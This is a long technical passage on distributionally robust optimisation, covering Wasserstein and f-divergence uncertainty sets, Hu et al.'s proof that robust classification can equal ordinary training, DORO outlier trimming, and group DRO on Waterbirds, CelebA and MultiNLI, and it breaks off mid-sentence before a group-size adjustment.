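An f-divergence ball around photographs from old camera traps contains no photograph from a new one. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turn to Wasserstein balls because these include distributions with different points, and so allow some robustness to unseen data. The designer chooses a cost $c(z, z')$ for moving a unit of probability from $z'$ to $z$, often the squared distance between them. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one distribution into the other:

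$$W_c(Q,P) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}[c(z,z')],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing points from $Q$ with points from $P$. Setting the cost of changing a label to infinity restricts the adversary to the inputs.

The radius limits the average movement over all the training points. If movement is measured by squared distance and the radius is 0.9, the adversary can move every point by about 0.95, or move a tenth of them by 3 and leave the rest alone.

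Searching over all distributions in the ball looks hopeless, but there is an equivalent problem that deals with one training point at a time. For continuous losses and costs,

$$\max_{W_c(Q,P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)] = \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim P}\Big[\max_z\,\{\ell(z) - \lambda\, c(z,z')\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of transport. Each training point moves to wherever the loss minus its transport penalty is highest, and the right $\lambda$ makes the total transport equal the limit $\rho$.

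This also explains why worst-case distributions often put all their probability on few points. Each of the $n$ training points usually has a single best destination, and at most one has to split between two to use up the budget exactly. The worst case therefore needs no more than $n+1$ points, even if real data vary continuously.

In linear regression with squared error, one can solve the adversary's problem by hand. Suppose the labels are fixed and the predictor is $\beta^{\top}x$. Moving an input by $\Delta$ changes the prediction error by $\beta^{\top}\Delta$, so a mean squared movement of $\rho$ can raise the root-mean-square error by at most $\sqrt{\rho}\,\|\beta\|$. The adversary achieves this by moving each input in proportion to its existing error. The worst-case loss is therefore

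$$\big(\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}} + \sqrt{\rho}\,\|\beta\|\big)^2.$$

Minimising it amounts to regularisation, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to the training loss. Sinha and colleagues note that such exact conversions exist only for a limited class of convex losses and costs.

For neural networks, they fix the penalty weight $\lambda$ instead of the radius. Their algorithm draws a training example, changes it by gradient ascent to increase the loss minus the penalty for moving it, and then updates the model on the changed example. This resembles adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to mislead it. The usual version limits how far each input can move, whereas the Wasserstein version limits how far inputs move on average. If the loss is smooth and $\lambda$ is high enough, gradient ascent finds the worst case, and training takes 5 to 10 times as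 long as ordinary training. For networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, finding the worst case is NP-hard.

A large penalty for moving points away from the training data corresponds to a small radius. Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness, mainly against changes that a person would not notice in an image. A photograph from a new camera site usually differs from the training images by much more than that.

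### Sampling error and real shift

People use these balls to guard against either sampling error, which is the difference between a finite sample and the distribution that produced it, or distribution shift. The two uses require different radii.

Duchi and Namkoong shrink the radius as the number of examples $n$ grows. In the notation used here, their radius is $\delta = 2\rho/n$, where $\rho$ depends on the desired confidence and does not grow with $n$. In the two-loss example with $\rho = 3$, the worst-case loss exceeds the mean by 0.044 for 1,000 examples and by 0.0044 for 100,000, and this gap approaches zero as the data accumulate. Even so, they find that when the model is correctly specified, the robust estimate has a bias that ordinary training avoids.

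A shift does not get smaller because the training set gets larger. If a group grows from a share $\alpha$ of the data to a share $p$ and nothing else changes, the new distribution lies at a chi-square distance of

$$\frac{(p-\alpha)^2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

from the old one. Growth from 10% to 31% requires $\delta = 0.5$, whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. With 100,000 examples, that is about 8,000 times the radius for sampling error.

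The designer can use the data to help set the radius for sampling error, with a theorem or held-out examples. The data are much less informative about a future shift. Held-out examples come from the same distribution as the rest, so cross-validation tends to select a radius that suits sampling error but may be far too small for the shift. To account for the shift, the designer needs outside information, such as how much the data changed between past years or differed between hospitals.

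For Wasserstein balls, even sampling error can demand a large radius. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the standard bound on the radius at which the ball contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence:

$$\varepsilon \le K\, N^{-1/\max\{d,\,2p\}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples, $d$ is the data's dimension, $p$ is the order of the Wasserstein distance, and $K$ is a constant that depends on the confidence and the type of distribution. For $p = 1$, halving this bound takes 4 times as many samples in two dimensions, about 1,000 times as many in ten, and about a billion times as many in thirty.

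Many applications don't need the ball to contain the true distribution, since the worst-case loss can be a valid upper limit even if the ball misses it. Chaouach and colleagues acknowledge work that avoids the dependence on dimension by tailoring the radius to a particular decision problem. They still want the ball to contain the true distribution because some control problems involve many successive decisions under the same uncertainty.

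### What else a large ball contains

A ball large enough to contain the real shift also contains every other distribution at the same distance. In the two-loss example, suppose that one region supplies 10% of the images and that a fifth of its images are hard. If the region's share rises to 31%, the model's loss rises from 0.29 to 0.33. The smallest chi-square ball that contains this shift has a radius of 0.5, and its worst-case loss is 0.69, which comes from giving more weight to every hard image, whatever its region. If the test data came only from this region, the loss would be 0.48, but the ball would need a radius of 9 and its worst-case loss would be 2.0. The guarantees are loose because the divergence depends on how much probability changes, but not on which examples change together.

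Wasserstein balls are also too cautious in the sensor example. Suppose again that the sensor may drift by up to 1 in either direction. If the ball is defined by mean squared distance with labels fixed, it needs a radius of $\rho = 1$ to include a drift of 1. Subtracting the temperature $Y$ from every reading also moves the readings by a mean squared distance of 1, because $Y$ has variance 1. The ball therefore includes a distribution in which the readings contain only noise, with variance 0.25.

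On that distribution, the predictor $aX$ has a risk of $1 + 0.25a^2$, so the robust choice is $a = 0$. This predictor ignores the sensor and has a risk of 1.00. At a drift of 1, the shift that determined the ball's radius, the robust predictor therefore does worse than ordinary training with no protection, which has a risk of 0.84. The predictor planned for drift alone has a risk of 0.56.

A smaller radius is less harmful. Covering a drift of 0.5 requires a ball with $\rho = 0.25$, and the regression formula then gives $a = 0.6$. This is close to the 0.67 obtained by planning for drift alone. The guarantee is still loose, because it bounds the risk at 0.64 while the actual risk at the largest drift is 0.34.

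### A case where the ball is the least cautious choice

A theorem by Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, contrasts with these examples. It concerns someone who has $T$ independent samples and must estimate the expected cost of a decision. The authors call it *disappointment* when the actual expected cost is higher than the estimate. The plain sample average typically disappoints about half the time, however many samples there are, because it is about as likely to be too low as too high.

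They require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rT}$, for every possible distribution and every decision. Many estimators satisfy this, and the aim is to find the one that adds the least to the sample average. The answer is a worst case over a ball of radius $r$ in relative entropy:

$$\hat c_r(x) = \max_{P}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\text{cost of } x] : \sum_i \hat P(i)\ln\frac{\hat P(i)}{P(i)} \le r\Big\},$$

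where $\hat P(i)$ is the observed frequency of outcome $i$. Any other estimator that is a continuous function of these frequencies and satisfies the requirement gives an estimate at least as high, for every decision and every possible dataset.

The proof has two parts. First, if the true distribution lies in the ball, the worst case is at least the true cost, so disappointment can occur only when the observed frequencies are more than $r$ away from the true distribution. Sanov's theorem, a classical result about rare samples, shows that the probability of this falls at rate $r$. Second, suppose that another estimator gives a lower estimate for some set of observed frequencies. Some distribution strictly inside the ball then has a cost above that estimate. If that distribution is the true one, frequencies close to those observed occur too often for the other estimator to meet the requirement.

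The observed frequencies come first in this formula, which lets the adversary give some probability to outcomes that have not yet occurred. If every sample so far had the same outcome and $r = 0.05$, the adversary could still give the others a combined probability of up to 4.9%. The more common Kullback-Leibler ball, with its exponential weights, reverses the order of the two distributions and excludes unseen outcomes. Van Parys and colleagues show that this version is not optimal in the same sense.

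For small $r$, the estimate exceeds the sample average by about $\sqrt{2r}$ times the standard deviation of the cost, as in a chi-square ball with $\delta = 2r$. With $T$ samples and $d$ possible outcomes, the probability of disappointment is at most $(T+1)^d e^{-rT}$. In the two-loss example, $d = 2$, and limiting this bound to 5% with 1,000 samples requires $r = 0.017$. The estimated loss is then 0.41, compared with an average of 0.29. With 100,000 samples and the same 5% bound, the estimate falls to 0.30.

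The theorem is therefore a good answer to the charge of loose guarantees, but only for sampling error. It assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the samples, so it does not justify any choice of radius for a distribution shift. It also assumes a finite number of outcomes, and the optimality holds in the limit of many samples. "Least conservative" refers to the estimated cost, so another method could choose a decision with a lower actual cost and still rank below this one because its estimate was higher.

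### Tighter balls

One way to tighten a ball is to use known structure. Chaouach and colleagues assume that the data consist of independent components, such as disturbances to separate robots. They build a small Wasserstein ball for each component and combine them, so the radii depend on the dimension of each component instead of the whole. For ten independent one-dimensional components and $p = 1$, halving each radius takes four times as many samples, while halving the radius of an ordinary ball takes about 1,000 times as many. The confidence levels multiply, so ten balls at 99.5% give about 95% overall. The method helps with sampling error when independence is a realistic assumption, which it isn't for the pixels of an image.

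Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give sampling error and adversarial changes separate budgets. The adversary first moves the training data within a Wasserstein ball and then changes the result within a relative-entropy ball of the kind that Van Parys and colleagues recommend. They proposed this because, in their experiments with the plain Wasserstein method, training past a certain point made the model less robust on test data. They report that adding the relative-entropy ball greatly reduces this problem. They also warn that too large a budget for adversarial changes may worsen performance on unaltered data.

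Their proof is less reassuring, because it requires a statistical budget larger than roughly the number of small balls needed to cover the space of possible data, divided by the number of examples. Liu and colleagues argue that this requirement is practical because image datasets vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, about 13 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 26 to 43 for the photographs of ImageNet. But dividing a 13-dimensional cube into cells a tenth as wide takes $10^{13}$ cells, far more than the number of images in either dataset. By this rough count, the budget would have to be so large that the guarantee would mean little, however well the method works in practice.

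Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, address the worry that a worst case on a few points may protect against the wrong distributions. They add an entropy term to the transport cost, which makes it expensive to send a training point to a single destination. Each point $x$ instead spreads over a cloud with density proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell(z) - \lambda\, c(x,z)}{\lambda\epsilon}\Big).$$

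As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the clouds shrink to the points where the usual Wasserstein worst case moves the data. For larger $\epsilon$, the worst case is a smooth distribution, and the method no longer has to solve the hard maximisation for each point. At the smallest possible radius, the method becomes ordinary training on blurred data.

Wang and colleagues report that their method did better out of sample than ordinary training, Wasserstein DRO and Kullback-Leibler DRO in newsvendor, portfolio and classification problems. But a more realistic worst case does not always lead to a different model. For a linear loss on unbounded data, their formula is the average loss plus a multiple of the norm of the coefficients, as in Wasserstein DRO, so blurring changes only the size of the penalty. The designer must also set two parameters, the radius and $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues choose $\epsilon$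 by cross-validation, which has the same limitation under shift as when it is used to choose the radius.

In 2025, excessive caution was still an open complaint about Wasserstein balls. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call it a persistent challenge and criticise the plain method for shrinking coefficients too far towards zero. They assume that the designer already has a model from related data, such as one trained on the health records of a large population, and now has a small sample from the population of interest. In the strict version, the adversary may not move an input in any way that changes the old model's prediction. If the old model is linear with coefficients $\theta$, the penalty in the regression formula becomes

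$$\sqrt{\rho}\,\min_{\kappa}\|\beta - \kappa\theta\|.$$

Large coefficients are no longer penalised if they are proportional to the old ones. A larger radius moves the new model towards the old one's direction instead of towards zero. With several old models, the new one can follow any weighted combination of them without penalty. A softer version, for a designer who trusts the old model less, discourages the forbidden movements without ruling them out.

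The theory covers linear regression and binary classification. The benefit depends on whether the old model is right about the directions that matter, and the adversary can no longer shift the data in those directions. If the old models together cover every direction, the adversary can't shift the data at all, and the method reduces to ordinary training. The sensor example has only one input, so any old model that uses it is enough to cause this, and the result is $a = 0.8$ with no protection against drift.

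## The 2018 proof that robust reweighting can leave a classifier unchanged

Worst-case training gives the same result as ordinary training when the adversary cannot shift the data, and it can also do so when the adversary has too much freedom. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved the second case in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for classifiers trained over f-divergence balls, whose members reweight the training data. They call the outcome "too pessimistic", meaning that a designer who prepares for a shift gains nothing and ends up with the classifier that best fits the training distribution.

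### Ranking classifiers by their worst case

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate. This is the average of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If the error rate is $e$, the 0-1 loss has mean $e$ and variance $e(1-e)$. For a chi-square ball of radius $\delta$, the worst case is the mean plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ standard deviations, so

$$\text{worst-case error} = e + \sqrt{\delta\, e(1-e)}.$$

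With $\delta = 0.5$, an error rate of 0.10 gives a worst case of 0.31, and an error rate of 0.20 gives 0.48. The formula holds up to $e = 1/(1+\delta)$, which is 0.67 here. At that point the adversary has moved all the probability onto the classifier's mistakes, so the worst case is 1 for this and any higher error rate.

Below that point the worst case always rises with $e$. Its slope is

$$1 + \sqrt{\delta}\;\frac{1-2e}{2\sqrt{e(1-e)}},$$

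which falls as $e$ grows but is still $(1+\delta)/2$ when the worst case reaches 1. Ranking classifiers by worst-case error is therefore the same as ranking them by ordinary error, except that the worst case can't separate classifiers that have all reached 1.

Theorem 1 extends this to every f-divergence ball. All mistakes have the same 0-1 loss, so the adversary gains nothing by weighting one more than another, and because $f$ is convex, equal weights give the smallest divergence for a given total weight on the mistakes. The worst case therefore depends only on the number of mistakes. The result also holds on a finite sample, so a designer who uses worst-case error to choose, say, the strength of regularisation will pick the setting with the lowest ordinary error.

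Suppose one satellite classifier mislabels every image from a region that supplies 10% of the data and makes no other mistakes, while another mislabels 11% of the images in every region. Their worst-case errors are 0.31 and 0.33, so the criterion ranks the first classifier higher even though it gets every image from one region wrong.

### Training with a surrogate loss

The 0-1 loss is hard to minimise directly, so people train classifiers with a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss. The usual substitutes are *classification-calibrated*, meaning that minimising them with unlimited data and no restriction on the model gives the Bayes optimal classifier, which predicts the most probable label for each input.

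Theorem 2 shows that worst-case training over an f-divergence ball has the same property. It assumes that the learner knows the true training distribution and can use any measurable function as its model. It also requires $f$ to be differentiable and the loss to be calibrated and to treat the classes symmetrically, as the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses do. Any solution then makes the same predictions as the Bayes optimal classifier wherever the adversary's distribution has nonzero probability, and at least one solution makes the same predictions everywhere. If the divergence is Kullback-Leibler and the loss is bounded, every solution does.

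To see why, suppose all inputs look alike, 10% of them have label 1 and the rest have label 0. The model predicts a single number $c$ and incurs the squared error. Ordinary training gives $c = 0.10$. With a chi-square radius of 0.5, the adversary raises the share of label 1 to 31%, so the robust prediction is 0.31. Beyond a radius of about 1.8, the prediction stays at 0.5, because above 0.5 the examples with label 0 would have the larger loss and the adversary would switch to them. The prediction therefore becomes less confident but never crosses to label 1.

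Real training uses finite data and a restricted model. For this case, Theorem 3 considers models with a single real-valued output $\hat y$ and a differentiable loss $\ell$. It shows that any stationary point of worst-case training (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a *steeper* loss, one that satisfies

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial \hat y} = h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y}$$

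for some function $h$ that is non-negative, non-constant and never decreasing. In the proof, $h(\ell)$ is the weight that the adversary gives to an example with loss $\ell$.

For the Kullback-Leibler ball these weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$. The logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the output multiplied by the label, $+1$ or $-1$. If the radius makes $\tau = 1$, multiplying the slope of this loss by $e^{\ell}$ gives the slope of the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, so worst-case training replaces one standard classification loss with another. Minimising either one targets the best classifier for the training distribution, but the exponential loss is much steeper for bad mistakes. At $m = -5$ its slope has size 148, compared with 0.99 for the logistic loss, so a single mislabelled example can change the model much more.

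Theorem 3 does not rule out a change in the classifier. If the model is limited to straight boundaries, a steeper loss may well move the boundary. But nothing makes it move in a direction that protects against distribution shift, and Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good.

This conclusion does not usually apply to regression, because people usually train and test regression models with the same loss. In the example with 10% of labels equal to 1, suppose that someone needs the predicted number itself. Moving the prediction from 0.10 to 0.31 lowers the worst-case squared error from 0.26 to 0.21 but raises the ordinary error from 0.09 to 0.13. Robust training therefore does protect against the worst case here, although the steeper loss also makes regression more sensitive to outliers.

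### Tying the weights together

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. Classifiers are trained with one loss but judged by another in use, and the adversary can set each example's weight independently.

Their repair restricts the adversary. The designer sorts the training data into categories $z$, called latent categories, and assumes that only their proportions can change. The distribution of inputs and labels within each category stays fixed, so all examples in a category share one weight. If category $z$ has share $p_z$ and risk $R_z$, the worst case over a chi-square ball of moderate radius is

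$$R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_z p_z (R_z - R)^2}.$$

The added term measures how unevenly the model performs across categories. When the categories are regions, the satellite classifier that fails in one region still has a worst-case error of 0.31. The classifier with 11% error in every region now has a worst-case error of 0.11, so it ranks ahead of the first.

The categories have to come from outside knowledge. They might be the classes, subtypes of a class (such as influenza A, B and C) or the times and places where people collected the data. Hu and colleagues reason that data from the same situation are likely to "share the same destiny" when conditions change. A poor choice of categories can turn the criterion back into ordinary error. For example, if the classifier that fails in one region has a 10% error rate in every season, grouping its data by season makes the added term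 zero. Group DRO later used the same kind of grouping.

Hu and colleagues tested linear models on eight datasets, with $\delta = 0.5$ and 50 random splits into training and test data. For each method, they measured ordinary error and the worst-case error when only the category proportions change. The table shows some of their results for Kullback-Leibler balls, with the classes as categories. "Unstructured" means DRO with a separate weight for each example, and all figures are percentages.

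| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM | Unstructured | Structured | Worst-case error: ERM | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

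On Adult, unstructured DRO changed almost nothing, while the structured form raised the ordinary error by 3.4 points and cut the worst-case error by 11.3 points. On Phishing, the structured form gave some protection without raising the ordinary error. On Satimage, it added 7 points to the ordinary error and gave no protection. The test also favours the structured form, since it was evaluated on the same shift it had been trained for.

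On Adult, unstructured DRO achieved its training objective, lowering the worst-case logistic loss over the full ball from 1.28 to 0.69, but 0.69 is also the loss of a uniform prediction. The average loss on ordinary data rose from 0.33 to 0.65. The classifier's decisions stayed the same but lost nearly all their confidence, much as expected from the theory. A chi-square ball with the same $\delta$ raised the average loss less, to 0.41, but again left the errors almost unchanged.

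### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

Worst-case training over the same kind of ball produced a much more favourable result the same year. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) used it to protect minority groups when the training data contain no demographic labels. They drew on John Rawls's idea of judging an arrangement by how it treats the worst-off.

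The method requires only the share $\alpha$ of the smallest group. No example is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common within a group as in the whole population, so the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples is at least as high as the average loss of any group. Lowering that average lowers an upper bound on the loss of every group, including groups that nobody has thought of.

Hashimoto and colleagues make a different assumption about the loss from the classification theorems. They treat the task as general loss minimisation, so a group is affected by the same loss that the model trains on, whereas Hu and colleagues care about the 0-1 loss of the deployed classifier. For example, a model might have a log loss of 0.1 on 90% of people and 2.0 on a minority of 10%, while a robust alternative has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. The robust model raises the average loss from 0.29 to 0.35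 but lowers the worst-case loss for $\delta = 0.5$ from 0.69 to 0.46. The minority is much better off if its members depend on the predicted probabilities, since the true label now gets 45% instead of 14%. But if there are only two classes, both models still misclassify the whole minority, because both probabilities are below one half.

### Models that can fit every example

The argument for regression assumed that a model must trade one example's loss against another's. Large neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples and can fit every example. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, showed that fitting every example can remove the benefit of reweighting, even when training and testing use the same squared loss.

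Their theory covers any method that repeatedly weights the training examples and takes a step to reduce the weighted loss. This includes importance weighting, where the weights are fixed, and most forms of DRO, where they can change from step to step. For a linear model, each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If these inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example exactly. Any weighting that drives the training error to zero must therefore end at the same parameters as ordinary training from the same starting point.

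Consider a model with three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training inputs, $(1,0,0)$ with target 1 and $(0,1,0)$ with target $-1$. Training ends with the parameters at $(1,-1,0)$ however the two examples are weighted, as long as both weights stay positive. Giving the second example nine times the weight of the first makes the model fit it sooner, but the model still ends up fitting both.

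Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Importance weighting and group DRO converged to the same parameters as ordinary training. They then proved that, for wide neural networks, the gap between the outputs of the reweighted and ordinary networks at any test input shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. The proof requires a smooth activation function, a small learning rate and weights on the training examples that settle at positive values, and it applies to networks trained for an unlimited time.

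The weights matter only if the model leaves some training error, so one option is to stop training early. Another is regularisation, but Zhai and colleagues prove that it must be strong enough to lower training performance significantly, or the model will stay close to the ordinary one.

### Hard examples and wrong ones

The same four researchers had earlier found that DRO gave poor, unstable results on realistic tasks without group labels. In *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021), they traced much of the trouble to outliers, which DRO weights heavily because their losses are high. Their first test used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training records, DRO had lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and in the worst of four demographic groups, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training.

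They then trained an ordinary model, deleted the 200 records with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 records. On the remaining data, DRO performed well and was stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ordinary training got slightly worse and DRO got much worse. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the deletions may have removed some valid but difficult records, but the label-flipping result supports the same explanation without that ambiguity.

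Their remedy, called distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), supposes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training distribution $P_{\text{train}}$ is contaminated. It minimises

$$\inf_{P'}\Big\{\max_{Q\in\,\mathcal U(P')} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;:\; P_{\text{train}} = (1-\epsilon)P' + \epsilon\tilde P' \text{ for some } \tilde P'\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal U(P')$ is the ball around $P'$. In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch by loss, drops the highest fraction $\epsilon$ and applies DRO to the rest.

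Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of examples, 2.0 on a difficult 9% and 8.0 on a mislabelled 1%. The average loss over the worst tenth, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 2.6, and the mislabelled examples have 10% of the weight in that average. Trimming the 1% of examples with the highest loss lowers the CVaR to 1.8, the same as on the clean data.

The formula combines two approaches usually found in different fields, which Jose Blanchet and colleagues distinguish by timing. DRO assumes the worst about future data because it prepares for a change after the decision, while robust statistics can look for the most favourable reading of existing data because the contamination came before the decision. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), which adapts the trimming to a Bayesian form of DRO, likewise calls it an additional "optimistic" layer.

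Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, on photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and on online comments (CivilComments). The table gives the percentage accuracy in the worst group.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | Trimmed CVaR | Chi-square | Trimmed chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

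Trimming helped in every comparison, though some gaps are within the margin of error. The CelebA row also shows that DRO without group labels can improve a classifier's accuracy on a minority group. This is consistent with the 2018 theorems, because a steeper loss can move the boundary of a real model, and the worst group is not the worst distribution in the ball. However, the gain came with a large drop in average accuracy on CelebA, from 95.0% to 82.8% with plain CVaR.

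The experiments also used group labels to choose the best model from each training run. Zhai and colleagues tried several ways to choose without the labels and found none satisfactory. Selecting with group labels may make an unstable method look better than it is, since a run that fluctuates widely has more chances to score well by luck. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of plain CVaR had a standard deviation of 21.5 points during training, compared with 16.8 after trimming and 8.6 for ordinary training.

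In their tests of different settings on CelebA, both trimmed methods did best at $\alpha = 0.25$. The smallest group there has a share of about 0.8%, so the guarantee for unlabelled groups requires $\alpha = 0.008$. Covering every group therefore took a set far larger than the one that gave the best worst-group accuracy.

Trimming has a similar difficulty with small groups because, like plain DRO, it does not distinguish wrong labels from valid examples on which the model performs badly. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a value Zhai and colleagues used on CelebA, it could in principle discard all of the smallest group. The best value in their tests was 0.005.

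The theorem gives only a very loose guarantee. If the root-mean-square loss is at most $\sigma$, the theorem limits a group's loss to three times the trimmed CVaR or to $3\alpha^{-1}\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}$, whichever is larger. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the second figure is $3.0\sigma$, only slightly below the limit of $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or $3.2\sigma$, that already follows from the bound on the root-mean-square loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the DORO algorithm has no proof of convergence, that it can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data, and that the error rates are worse than those robust statistics can achieve under comparable conditions on the data.

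Wasserstein balls have a similar problem. If 1% of the training points lie 30 units from where they belong, moving them back gives a mean squared distance of $0.01 \times 30^2 = 9$ over the whole dataset. An ordinary ball therefore needs a radius of at least $\sqrt{9} = 3$ to be sure of containing the clean distribution, and the adversary could then move every point by 3 units. Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO handles contamination separately from the radius. One way to build the set is to include every distribution within a small radius of the data that remain after some choice of 1% of the points is removed. Since nobody knows which points are bad, the set must allow for every possible choice, so it is still larger than a small ball around clean data would be.

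## Worst cases over known groups, from 2019

One way to keep the adversary from singling out mislabelled examples is to let it change only the proportions of known groups, as Hu and colleagues did with latent categories. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the idea to large neural networks and dropped the limit on how far the proportions can move. In their version of group DRO, the uncertainty set contains every mixture of the $m$ training groups:

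$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\;\; \sum_{g=1}^m q_g = 1\Big\}.$$

Group DRO lets a group that supplies 1% of the training data grow to 100%, a chi-square distance of 99. A chi-square ball of that radius would also let the adversary put all the probability on whichever 1% of examples had the highest losses. Group DRO does not allow this, because the examples within a group keep their relative frequencies.

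No mixture has a higher risk than the worst group, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on that group, and the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta).$$

At the solution, two or more groups often have the same highest risk. If one group had a higher risk than all the others, small changes to the model could usually lower that risk until it matched another group's.

### The algorithm

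One could simply train on the worst group at every step, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs gives each group a weight $q_g$ and alternates between two updates. The first raises the weights of groups with high losses:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}},$$

where $L_g$ is the current loss on a sample from group $g$ and $\eta$ is a step size. The second is an ordinary gradient step on the model, with each group's loss multiplied by its new weight.

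Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.0, and $\eta = 0.1$. Each step multiplies the ratio of the second group's weight to the first's by 1.08, so after 50 steps the second group has 98% of the weight. In real training, the extra weight lowers that group's loss, and the ratio stops changing once the two losses are equal.

If the losses are convex, the worst-group risk of the model averaged over $T$ steps approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, although the bound on the gap grows with the number of groups. Training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

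### Why the networks needed regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets where an irrelevant attribute usually predicts the label. They built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a model predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, so the rarest group is pairs whose second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

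Each combination of label and attribute forms a group. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The "strong penalty" on large parameters is 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size, and "early stopping" means training for only one to three passes over the training data.

| Dataset | Regularisation | Average: ERM | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
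| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

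With standard regularisation, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA and barely improved it on MultiNLI. The networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, which left almost nothing for the robust objective to improve. Zhai and colleagues later analysed this problem for reweighting in general. Waterbirds is a partial exception. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 60.0% to 76.9%, although the paper's text reports no improvement in this setting.

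On CelebA, the worst-case training loss of these unregularised models was far too optimistic as a guarantee, rather than too cautious. The worst group's training accuracy was 100%, but its test accuracy was 41.1%. The group guarantee relies on the sample representing each group well, and a large network can memorise 1,387 blond men without learning to recognise others.

Strong regularisation prevents the network from fitting every training example, so higher accuracy on some groups means lower accuracy on others. Ordinary training sacrifices accuracy on the small groups. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy under strong regularisation fell to 35.7% even on the training data. Group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy at 97.5%, and most of that carried over to the test data. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points, which was small compared with the gains for the worst group.

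Small groups still tend to do worse on test data than in training. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss that depends on its size $n_g$:

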